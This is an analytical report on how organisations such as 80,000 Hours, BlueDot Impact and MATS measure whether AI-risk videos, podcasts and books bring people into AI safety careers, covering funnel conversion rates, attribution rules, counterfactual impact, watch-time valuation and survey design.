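# Measuring how many people AI risk media brings into AI safety courses, fellowships and jobs

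## The route from audience to job and the terms used to measure it

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Many people in the field first came across its ideas in a book, podcast or video, and the organisations that make such media often justify the expense by pointing to audience members who later took up the work. The two quantities that matter are how many audience members end up in AI safety jobs and how many of those people would have ended up there anyway. Public data provide a rough idea of the first but very little information about the second, and readers can easily confuse the two.

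### Three organisations and their main funder

Most of the available figures come from three non-profit organisations. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to use their careers to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Since early 2025 it has concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 describes six programmes. The website, podcast and video team inform people, while one-to-one advising, a job board and a service that sends hiring managers lists of candidates steer them towards jobs. Running the organisation cost $10.38 million in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, it had received about £45 million by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the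 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, which students take in small groups. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. More than 10,000 people have since taken its courses, and it has raised $71 million, according to its *About us* page. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists a three-year grant of $25,649,888 to BlueDot that Open Philanthropy recommended.

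MATS, a later step on the route, is a full-time, 12-week research fellowship, mostly in Berkeley and London. Each fellow works with a mentor from a company or research group such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. MATS offers the cohort starting in January 2027 a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists roughly $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, of which about $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

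Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals for courses, fellowships and events as well as books, podcasts and documentaries. It describes their common purpose partly as "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems". A grantmaker choosing between a documentary and a bootcamp needs a common unit to compare them, and the number of people who enter the field is the obvious one.

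*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker on the team that makes these grants, argues that recruiting has a multiplier effect. A little time spent drawing an equally talented friend into the field yields a whole career's worth of safety research, far more than the same time spent doing the research oneself. This holds only if talented people are fairly easy to persuade, which conversion figures are supposed to help test. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and it ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 partly to find out what its own grants had achieved. A separate Coefficient Giving programme funds career-advice organisations in several countries, and its *RFP on Effective Careers* (a request for proposals) includes forecasts of impact, cost-effectiveness and track record among its criteria.

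Organisations seeking money use the same terms. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026*, a pitch for $5 million, reports that 5% of the students on its January 2022 course were working on AI safety when they started and 37% were two years later. When Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, asked donors to fund extra fellows at $40,800 each, he told them that 80% of the programme's earlier alumni work on AI safety.

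Organisations also use these figures to set their own budgets. Over two and a half years 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and its newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 names at the end of 2022 to about 563,000 at the end of 2024. Despite this growth at an early stage of the route, an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting the most promising users cheaply enough, and the organisation cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

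### The stages

The route is usually described as a funnel, a sequence of stages with fewer people at each. The first stage is exposure, when somebody watches a video or reads an article. Some of those people click a link or subscribe to a newsletter. Some of them apply to a course, the course admits some applicants, and some of the admitted students complete it. A few graduates go on to a fellowship and then to a job, and the last stage is staying in the job. A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach a later one.

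Admission differs from the stages before and after it because the organisation makes the decision. MATS applicants go through a general application with a reasoning test, then further evaluations that vary by track, then a review in which mentors may set interviews and work tests. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should still graduate in 2026. A low admission rate can result from weak applicants or from a shortage of places. For example, the advising service at 80,000 Hours received 909 applications and held 284 calls in 2020 (31 calls per hundred applications), then received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls in 2024 (14 per hundred). Its rate fell by more than half even though it held more than four times as many calls.

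The share of alumni working in the field at one point in time is an incomplete measure of the end of the funnel. MATS states that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The other 25% could include people who never found such a job, people who found one and left, and people still at university, which are quite different outcomes for a funder.

### An invented example

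Suppose a video about AI risk has 1,000,000 viewers. Of these, 10,000 click through to a course's page, 500 apply, 100 graduate and 5 get jobs in AI safety. All the numbers are made up.

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before | Share of all viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 1,000,000 | – | 100% |
| Clicks | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Applications | 500 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Course graduates | 100 | 20% | 0.01% |
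| Jobs | 5 | 5% | 0.0005% |

Multiplying the steps gives an overall rate of 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or one job for every 200,000 viewers. The five people hired are also 5% of graduates and 1% of applicants, so a percentage can't be interpreted without knowing its denominator. The 20% in the fourth row combines admission with completion. If the course admitted 400 people and 300 dropped out, it has a teaching problem, but if it admitted 105 and nearly all finished, it may only need more places.

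The table shows only how many people passed through, which is five. If the records are good, there is no need to dispute that count.

Attribution is the rule that determines which source gets credit for a career move. Suppose two of the five people who got jobs had followed a podcast about AI for years before they saw the video, and a third already belonged to a university AI safety group. If every source a person used gets credit, the video is credited with five jobs, the course with five, the podcast with two and the group with one, a total of thirteen credits for five jobs. If only the first source counts, the video is credited with two. Double counting matters when one funder pays for several stages, because a person who reads 80,000 Hours, takes a BlueDot course and then becomes a MATS fellow can appear as a success in all three organisations' figures.

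Survey answers can overlap in the same way. In 2023 Asya's team asked people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers. Of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, and some may well have named both.

Neither the head count nor the credit settles how many of the five would have arrived anyway. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme or the media. If three of the five would have found their way into AI safety jobs through friends or the news, the video and the course together added two people. Put a price on it: if the video and the course cost $100,000 together, that is $20,000 per job but $50,000 per additional person, and if all five would have come regardless, the money added nobody. (Some who would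 have come anyway may have come sooner, and an employer might have filled the same posts with other people; both complicate the sum.)

A course can have a high conversion rate without causing many placements. If it admitted only people who already had job offers, it would convert nearly all of them but change almost nothing. A course for people who had never considered the field might place only one graduate in fifty, yet have caused all of those placements.

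Published figures include all of these kinds, often on the same page. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who in 2024 got a job or other opportunity that they had found on its job board, which is a count of people who passed through the board. For its candidate lists, it reports 24 placements since 2023, out of 491 searches, where the search had some counterfactual effect. The second figure is much closer to what a funder wants to know, and it makes no sense to add the two together. MATS quotes a stronger claim from Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". As a founder, Hobbhahn is better placed than anyone to judge, but even he cannot observe what would have happened in 2023 without MATS. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, describes such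 answers as a "subjective view, not a controlled estimate".

### How real careers depart from the diagram

The funnel came to AI safety from the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In *The funnel model*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sorted people into an audience, followers, participants, contributors and a core, and matched its projects to the steps between them. Agarwalla and Khandelwal later argued that the model has important limitations and proposed an alternative. Many of the model's problems are visible in individual careers, and Asya collected several career histories from people whose work seemed especially valuable. Because these people were selected for their success, their histories show which routes are possible but not how common each one is.

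Hobbhahn's route was close to the textbook order, but very slow. In his first week of university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, did part-time safety research on a grant in 2022, and joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023, eight years after he got the book. He then went to Apollo. Anyone evaluating the book's effect on him in the first six years would have found a student who had done no safety work.

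Max, another of Asya's subjects, skipped most of the stages. He had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming but did not know that anyone worked on making it safe. At a retreat he met a researcher who offered him a teaching assistant position at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. That led to an internship and a job. Because he taught at the bootcamp, he never appears as one of its graduates.

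Kidd read the forum LessWrong in high school but did not expect advanced AI any time soon. He came back to the subject around 2020 through effective altruism and took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, which BlueDot's founders later ran. Two research institutes turned him down before he joined the MATS pilot, and he now helps to run MATS. A placement can therefore be a job running one of the programs that bring people into the field, and anyone who counts placements has to decide whether that is the outcome they wanted.

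*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes the field's pipelines as "leaky". The word fairly describes stages that lose good people, but some of those people return. MATS encourages rejected candidates to reapply and routinely accepts people who have applied many times. Success rates therefore depend on whether they are calculated per application or per person. A candidate accepted on the third attempt adds one success and two failures to the first rate, but only one success to the second.

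Because people reach each job by several routes, the share of new hires who saw a video does not show what share of its viewers were hired. Suppose AI safety employers hired 50 people that year, including the five who had watched the invented video. Then 10% of new hires had seen the video, but 0.0005% of its viewers were hired. A survey of people already in the field, such as the one in which 20% named 80,000 Hours, gives only the first kind of figure. Calculating a conversion rate would also require a count of everyone who used 80,000 Hours and went elsewhere.

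The delay between watching a video and getting a job distorts conversion rates, and this is hardest to notice when the audience is growing. By mid-2025, mainly because of video, people had spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024. If some of those viewers take as long as Hobbhahn did to get a job, they will start those jobs in the early 2030s. Dividing this year's jobs by this year's viewers therefore compares two different groups of people, and the resulting conversion rate falls as the audience grows, whatever the new viewers eventually do.

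## Measuring the audience: views, watch time and its value

The audience is the easiest stage of the funnel to count because YouTube and other platforms count it automatically. A channel's owner can see how many times people started a video (views), how many hours they watched in total (watch time), how much of the video they watched on average and how many of them subscribed. The owner can also see the click-through rate, the share of people who clicked after YouTube showed them the video's title and thumbnail image. This rate depends heavily on the title and thumbnail. The team behind AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, tries dozens of thumbnails for each video and makes most of them after the launch, according to *how ai in context approaches thumbnails*.

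View counts don't show how many different people watched. Someone who watches a video twice adds two views, and someone who follows five channels about AI risk is counted in the totals of all five. Platforms break audiences down by age and country, but a channel owner can't tell whether a particular viewer is a machine learning student or a retired teacher, and usually can't follow viewers after they leave the site.

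### AI in Context's first two videos

80,000 Hours launched the channel in July 2025 with *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a 34-minute film about AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which rapid AI progress could end in human extinction. The second video, *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, came out in October and covers the incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, published the costs and results of both videos in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

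| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per engagement hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The original table dates the view counts to December 2024, which must be a mistake for December 2025, since neither video existed in 2024. The last row is also slightly off, because $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42. The difference hardly matters, because Messinger assumed, without asking the staff again, that the second video took the same number of staff hours as the first, about 450.

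The average view of either video lasted a little over nine minutes (watch hours divided by views). The first video was much cheaper per hour watched because it got more than three times as many views. A funder would want to know whether the team could repeat that, but Messinger isn't sure why the first did better. People shared it more (4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, against 1.1% for the second), and the subject seems to attract viewers whoever covers it, since a BBC World Service video about AI 2027 also did unusually well.

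### What an hour of watching is worth

To compare eleven cents per watch hour with the cost of its other work, 80,000 Hours needs an exchange rate between watching a video and, say, reading its website. Messinger estimates that a watch hour is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of a web-reading hour. Video viewers are a much less selected audience than people who seek out career advice, and they probably engage less deeply. But fewer of them would have found 80,000 Hours by themselves. That advantage is only partial, because many of the first video's early viewers came from the organisation's own newsletter.

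To get the cost of the equivalent of one reading hour, divide the cost of a watch hour by its relative value:

| Value of a watch hour, in reading hours | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| 1/30 | $3.30 | $11.70 |
| 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

By the same range, the first video's 1.4 million watch hours are worth between about 4,700 and 467,000 reading hours. People spent 157,239 hours reading the 80,000 Hours website in 2024, so the video was worth between about eleven days and three years of reading on the site at that rate.

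Messinger argues that even at 1/300 the cost is towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile in its other programmes, but gives no figures for those programmes. A crude comparison uses the whole organisation's figures for 2024, when it spent $10.38 million and recorded 578,733 hours of engagement with its content, or about $18 an hour. The first video matches that cost if a watch hour is worth about 1/160 of a reading hour, and the second if it is worth about 1/46. Both fractions are within Messinger's range, but they are too low. The $10.38 million also paid for advising and the job board, so an hour of reading must cost less than $18.

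The website's 6.6 million visits in 2024 lasted less than a minute and a half on average, so one hour of reading took about 42 visits, compared with about six views for an hour of watching the first video. Most of the website's value may come from a few people who read for a whole afternoon. If so, the average reading hour is a poor guide to the value of the average watch hour.

Messinger says the team lacks good data on who is watching and on whether the videos change what they do. When a reader asked what the programme was trying to achieve, Messinger replied that the team had no end metric yet, called this its biggest open question and hoped for more clarity within a quarter or two. The team also wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but had not decided which action. The first video ended with a section on what to do and links to organisations including 80,000 Hours and BlueDot,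 but the retrospective does not give the number of clicks, which would have been the next row of the funnel.

Since then, 80,000 Hours has published mostly about reach and staffing. Its *Half-year update* (2026), from March, reported that the video team had doubled in size. By May the first two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views (Koehler, 2026), and a third had passed 1 million (80,000 Hours, *Open position*, 2026). The third video, about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came with a new landing page that directs visitors to further reading, training or openings. 80,000 Hours' *Open Position on the Video Team* lists "running viewer research" among the possible tasks, so the organisation evidently wants to know more about its viewers. But its *Organisational reviews* page lists no update after the March one, and none of these publications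 names an end metric for video.

### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

A few months before the retrospective, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to rank AI safety channels on a common scale. GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing its estimates of what it costs to save a life. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

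The first three terms give minutes of watch time, and the three Qs are weights that an evaluator chooses.

Qa is the quality of the audience. It equals 1 for a random person from anywhere in the world and rises with influence, resources or talent. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, though one consisting only of the US president might score a billion.

Qf is fidelity, or how important a video's content is and how well the video conveys it. It is scored relative to an average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. An evaluator who values four minutes of another video as much as one minute of a Miles video should give the other video a score of 1/4.

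Qm measures how well the message matches the evaluator's goals, from −1 to 1. If an evaluator most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers, and cares half as much about their support for a pause in AI development, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5.

Abramovitch and Chen then divide by cost. They include unpaid work at its market rate and subtract what a channel earns from advertising and sponsors.

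Miles's own channel shows how the sum works. Abramovitch took the views and lengths from YouTube, assumed that people watched a third of each video and got 31.6 million minutes. Miles had received about $300,000 over three years from one grantmaker, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. The audience weight was 12, fidelity is 1 by definition, and a message weight of 1 completes the formula:

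31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ $1 million ≈ 379 QAVM per dollar

For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen calculated that paying people the average world income to watch videos would buy about 10 unweighted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 with a weight of 3 for its mostly American audience.

Miles replied with better data. People had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes, not 31.6 million. His videos for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, added an estimated 97.3 million minutes, and his grants totaled only about $300,000. These figures give about 5,700 QAVM per dollar, fifteen times the original estimate, with the same weights. Abramovitch had meant the $1 million to cover the value of Miles's time in the years without grants, and keeping that $1 million gives about 1,700 QAVM per dollar. None of these estimates includes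 Computerphile's own production costs.

The figures for other channels had similar problems. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, spent $4.4 million, but the grants Abramovitch could find suggested about $3.5 million. Michaël Trazzi, who posts AI safety clips on TikTok and longer interviews on YouTube, pointed out that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his TikTok watch time by a factor of about ten. Correcting this raised the estimate for the clips from 18 to 160 unweighted minutes per dollar. The host of AI in Context supplied the costs of its first video directly, but the total of $126,000 was still about a fifth less than Messinger's later figure, mainly because staff time was valued differently.

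Better records would fix most of this, but people could still disagree just as widely about the weights. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube interviews a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi applied the same three definitions and got 2.7.

Miles's high audience weight was based partly on a few reported career changes, so the resulting score can't serve as independent evidence that watching his videos leads to careers in AI safety. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at gatherings in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is good evidence that Miles has influenced people who are now in or near the field, but a survey of people already there can't give a conversion rate. Trazzi also objected that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber, so more of his viewers have had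 time to enter the field.

The ranking also covers only channels that got going. To estimate the average return on starting a channel, a funder would have to include the ones that collapsed. AI in Context entered the ranking based on one hit video, and Messinger warned at the time that the next video would probably do less well. It later cost more than three times as much per hour.

### Minutes or actions

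Several readers doubted that the formula should include minutes at all. One compared QAVMs to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. If anything, watch time is a weaker measure than bednets, because trials show roughly how many cases a bednet prevents and there is no comparable figure for careers per viewer minute.

Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first, so multiplying by length overrates long videos. Trazzi's TikTok clips ranked first by views per dollar, with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. Abramovitch replied that extra minutes lose only a little value, and asked when Dickens had ever acted on a video of less than a minute. Another reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video. Abramovitch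 was unsure about that choice, but would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. Those viewers would watch 300 to 360 million minutes, compared with 200 million for the short video, so Abramovitch was discounting the longer video's minutes by less than half.

Advertising rates provide outside evidence that partly supports each side. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, earned about $4 per thousand views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one. The longer video was four times the length but earned less than twice as much per view, which Spartz thought might be because YouTube shows fewer advertisements per minute in longer videos. Very short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view than long videos, which suggests that advertisers agree with Abramovitch about how little such clips influence people. However, advertisers are paying for purchases, and a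 career change is a much bigger decision.

Trazzi's alternative was to count actions instead of minutes. The formula would multiply views by the same three weights and then by the share of views that lead someone to do what the video asks. The best example was a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations, devoted entirely to getting viewers to email their political representatives with a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but led to fewer emails.

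Abramovitch did not really dispute the aim. He wrote that a funder is trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to government, and that minutes watched are an imperfect proxy for the engagement that leads to them. People often spend one to three years with effective altruism content before making a significant career change. Trazzi conceded that a video may be the first step in a change that takes years, which a count of immediate actions would miss.

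Counting actions seems better than counting minutes for tracing careers, provided the action is a step towards a career. An email to a politician takes seconds and requires no particular ability, so the Siliconversations result doesn't show how many viewers would apply to a course. Applications per 100,000 views would be much more informative. That figure would be too low for any video that influences people slowly, but it would record something viewers did. Minutes watched include viewing that influenced people, whether slowly or quickly, but also all the viewing that had no influence.

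An economics undergraduate at Berkeley later proposed testing the weights on real viewers. On Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, the student asked for $14,800 to run eight watch parties with ten people at each. The organiser would record how well participants understood the videos and whether they went on to explore the subject. Three paid raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos for accuracy and depth of reflection, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The project aimed to link YouTube statistics, such as click-through rates and repeat views, to signs of understanding. Its page gives no results.

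Even a successful study of this kind would answer only part of the question. People paid $40 an hour to watch a video in a room at Berkeley will probably watch more attentively than people scrolling through YouTube at home. Eighty participants might be enough to show that one style of video teaches more than another, but that is far too few to show how many viewers change career if the true rate is anything like one in thousands.

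### Engagement hours at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours measures its audience in engagement hours, the total time people spend on its website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles. This total excludes time spent on the job board and in advising, and most time from paid marketing. According to 80,000 Hours, it grew from 445,955 hours in 2022 to 531,374 in 2023 (up 19%) and 578,733 in 2024 (up 9%).

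The jump in 2025, when the total more than doubled, came mostly from AI in Context. By December 2025 its two videos had accumulated about 1.8 million watch hours, three times the organisation's total for 2024. How much they added after weighting depends on Messinger's exchange rate. If a watch hour is worth 1/3 of a reading hour, the two videos added the equivalent of about 606,000 hours, enough to double the 2024 total. At 1/300 they added about 6,000, or 1%. These comparisons treat every hour in the 2024 total as a reading hour, although most were podcast hours. Reporting the unweighted sum in effect assumes an exchange rate of 1, which is outside the range the organisation's own head of video considers reasonable.

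The podcast has changed in a similar way. YouTube accounted for 20% of the time people spent on it in 2024 and 64% in June 2025, after the team began releasing video interviews. 80,000 Hours cautions that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its audience elsewhere, which would make this growth less valuable than it looks. Visits to the website fell in the second half of 2025, mainly because the organisation had cut its paid marketing. Total hours can therefore rise steeply while fewer people visit the pages with detailed career advice.

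The later stages can also take only a limited number of interested viewers. Between 2022 and 2024, engagement hours rose by 30% and clicks on job board vacancies more than doubled, but the number of advising calls fell by 7%. The advising team had become more selective, and a shortage of staff was the main limit on its growth. A larger audience could still improve the quality of the people who get a call, if it contains stronger candidates. But unless 80,000 Hours hires more advisers or automates part of their work, even a video that sends thousands of good applicants to the advising service will mostly lengthen the queue.

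## How organisations link a person to a video, podcast or book

An organisation can find out which applicants came because of a video either by recording what people do, mainly by tracking their clicks, or by asking them afterwards. Click records are accurate but capture only a few moments in a person's history. Questions can cover events much further back, but the answers depend on people's memories, the wording of the question and who replies.

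### Tracked links and sign-up codes

A tracked link is a web address with a label at the end, such as the title of the video it appears under. When someone clicks it, the website stores the label. If that person then applies for a course on the same device, the organisation can match the application to the video. Podcast listeners can't click on a spoken advertisement, so sponsors often give each show its own short web address or sign-up code. A book bought in a shop leaves no such record, but a free copy ordered through a form does. 80,000 Hours gave away 32,312 books in 2024, and people are supposed to join its newsletter when they order one, which lets it contact them later.

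These methods work well for people who act immediately. Someone who watches a video on television, thinks about it for a month and then searches for the organisation by name will arrive without a label, and the organisation will record the search engine as the source. The records may also miss people who refuse cookies, the small files that let a website recognise returning visitors. 80,000 Hours had to adjust its growth figures because of changes to its cookie banner in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a faulty form also apparently let 1,700 people order free books without joining the newsletter, which would have made it harder to ask them later whether the book had affected their plans.

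Labels can also overstate a video's effect. If a viewer applies through the link and pastes it into a group chat, where three friends also use it to apply, the records show four applicants from the video, although only one of them watched it.

### First-touch, last-touch and multi-touch attribution

An organisation needs a rule for giving credit even when it has a complete history of a person's contacts. First-touch attribution gives all the credit to the earliest recorded contact. Last-touch attribution gives it all to the latest contact before the outcome, and multi-touch attribution divides it among several contacts.

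Dana, a hypothetical student, borrows a book about AI risk in 2021. She watches a long YouTube video on the subject in 2023 and starts listening to a podcast in 2024. In January 2025, she clicks a link in a newsletter and applies to an AI safety course.

| Dana's contact | First-touch | Last-touch | Multi-touch, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, 2021 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Video, 2023 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
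| Podcast, 2024 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Newsletter, 2025 | 0% | 100% | 25% |

First-touch attribution favours media that reach newcomers, while last-touch attribution favours whatever comes just before the application form, which is rarely a book. If the outcome is Dana's first job instead of her application, the last touch becomes the course, and the newsletter's credit drops from 100% to zero. Splitting credit equally avoids that jump but is no more likely to be right, because the book may have had nearly all the influence on her and the podcast none. An evaluator can use unequal shares, but then has to decide how large each should be.

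Gaps in the records often matter more than the choice of rule. The course provider's tracking system contains only the newsletter click, so all three rules give the newsletter full credit. The table also omits the friend who lent Dana the book. None of the rules estimates whether she would have applied anyway.

### "How did you hear about us?"

Many application forms and surveys ask people to name one source. People name the first contact with the organisation that they remember, which may have come years after they first encountered its ideas. In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours found that 61% of respondents had heard of effective altruism before they came across the organisation. 80,000 Hours can't have introduced those people to effective altruism, but it may still have introduced them to AI risk or persuaded them to change career.

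The same survey is an example of how easily this kind of data gets lost. 80,000 Hours also asked people where they had first heard of it, and 12% named a blog or website related to effective altruism, while 8% named a local group. But many people missed the question, possibly because of a software fault, so the sample was very small. 80,000 Hours also asked for the year of first contact, but the menu started at 2011 instead of a blank. Anyone who skipped the question appeared to have answered 2011, so 80,000 Hours had to discard all the answers for that year. A separate coding error hid 14 key questions from a large group of respondents, who later got a link to them.

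A list of options also limits what an organisation can learn. When 80,000 Hours asked how people had learned about effective altruism, 14% chose "Other". A quick look through their explanations suggested that 80,000 Hours' own sponsorships on YouTube and in newsletters, which the survey did not count separately, were among the most common sources. In the 2020 EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism, Rethink Priorities found 17 written answers that mentioned YouTube. Nine of them named the French channels Mr. Phi and Science4All, which an English-speaking survey designer could easily have left off a list.

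Written answers avoid that problem, but someone then has to sort them. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in problems that could affect the very long-term future, including AI risk. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation and went mainly to people whose careers the funder and its advisers expected to be especially valuable. Sorting the answers about first exposure required many judgement calls. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's online novel, and the reader loved it and spent months on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited the novel. It credited the friend only if the friend had contributed a lot to the experience. By that rule about 26% of respondents came through a personal contact, but another person played some part in 36% of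 first exposures. About 15% of respondents needed more than one label, usually because they had found several sources independently or couldn't remember which came first.

### Asking what influenced people

Tick-all questions let people name every source that mattered to them. According to 80,000 Hours' review, 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey ticked the organisation as important for getting involved in effective altruism, more than ticked any other factor, and 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. On a separate question that allowed only one answer, 16% said they had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours.

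The 59% figure is much higher than the 16% figure partly because people ticked 3.7 factors on average. The 34% figure also comes from a question that let respondents choose as many factors as they liked, but that question covered only the previous 12 months, and the total combines 80,000 Hours' website, podcast, job board and advising calls. None of the three figures is a share of people working in AI safety, and none measures how many people would have been less involved without 80,000 Hours.

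Asking for a single most influential source can change the results completely. In the 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours asked which other organisations, people or books had influenced respondents' careers, and 59% ticked CEA. When it asked for the most influential one, 7% chose CEA and 61% chose 80,000 Hours. The order can change too. The survey also covered individual CEA projects, including its online discussion forum and its EA Global conferences:

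| CEA project | Influential | Most influential |
|---|---|---|
| EA Forum | 64% | 25% |
| EA Global conferences | 44% | 48% |

The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense. Many people get something from reading a forum. Fewer attend a conference, but some of them meet a future employer there. A podcast is probably more like the forum. If so, podcasts will look important in tick-all questions and minor in single-choice ones, and both results may be accurate.

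Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey provides the most detailed comparison, because Rose measured influence on the same 217 people in four ways. Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased their expected positive impact, then chose the four most important items. Rose counted how often each source appeared in the full lists and in the top fours. Later, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, rated the effect of each, and named the three that had helped them most. Rose scored the ratings as 1 for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and used the same numbers with a minus sign for sources that had hindered people. A source that slightly helped ten people therefore scores as much as one that helped a single person a lot.

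The rankings depended on whether people had seen the list. Local and student groups came first or tied for first when respondents wrote their own answers, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Open Philanthropy moved from 13th or 15th place without the list to first or second with it. Rose advises mostly ignoring that result, because Open Philanthropy ran the survey, knew who had given each answer and had funded other organisations on the list. Rose also checked 50 respondents in detail. About 20% had put a source among their top four influences overall, but left it out of their top three from the list and chose something that had not been in their top four.

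Rose suspects that when people are shown an organisation's name and asked whether it helped them, they sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of something that mattered. Rose suggests giving the four measures about equal weight. That seems reasonable for errors caused by the wording, but it can't correct errors that all four measures share, such as the choice of whom to survey.

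The share of credit that went to books, blog posts and other content also depended on what else people could name. Content received 20–30% of the credit in the survey when it was compared only with organisations and discussion groups. When Rose added conversations with specific people, which only one measure allowed, content received about 15%. These categories together made up only 38% of the items in people's top fours, and the rest included a supportive family or an open mind. Content therefore accounted for about 6% of everything people listed (15% of 38%).

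Rose divided the credit for some items by hand, which is a form of multi-touch attribution. An answer such as "reading X and Y" counted as half a mention for each author, and credit for coaching at 80,000 Hours was split equally between the organisation and the coach.

In its 2023 survey of 329 people, Coefficient Giving also asked respondents to name four influences without giving them a list of options. Besides the university groups and 80,000 Hours, many people named writers. In the table that Asya published, Yudkowsky's writing has 37 mentions, Will MacAskill's 17, Peter Singer's 14, Nick Bostrom's and Toby Ord's 12 each and Scott Alexander's 9. These six writers have 101 mentions in total, so at most 31% of respondents named any of them. No YouTube channel appears in the table, but the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so it can't be used to judge AI in Context, which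 started in 2025.

Even a new survey of people in the field would be slow to detect the effect of new media. The median respondent to the 2020 survey had first encountered these ideas in 2015. Only about 2% of respondents had been introduced by a podcast, compared with about 7% in the more open EA Survey of the same year. Open Philanthropy attributed the difference mostly to timing, because its advisers had not yet got to know the newest arrivals.

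### Interviews

An interviewer can learn the order of events, follow up vague answers and ask what else was going on at the time. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on understanding how AI models work internally, gave Asya a history that a tick next to "80,000 Hours" on a form would not have captured. It began when he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14 and continued through a summer programme, a student group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. He says the call helped partly by introducing him to people working on AI safety, but adds that he already knew some of them and had lacked the initiative to get in touch.

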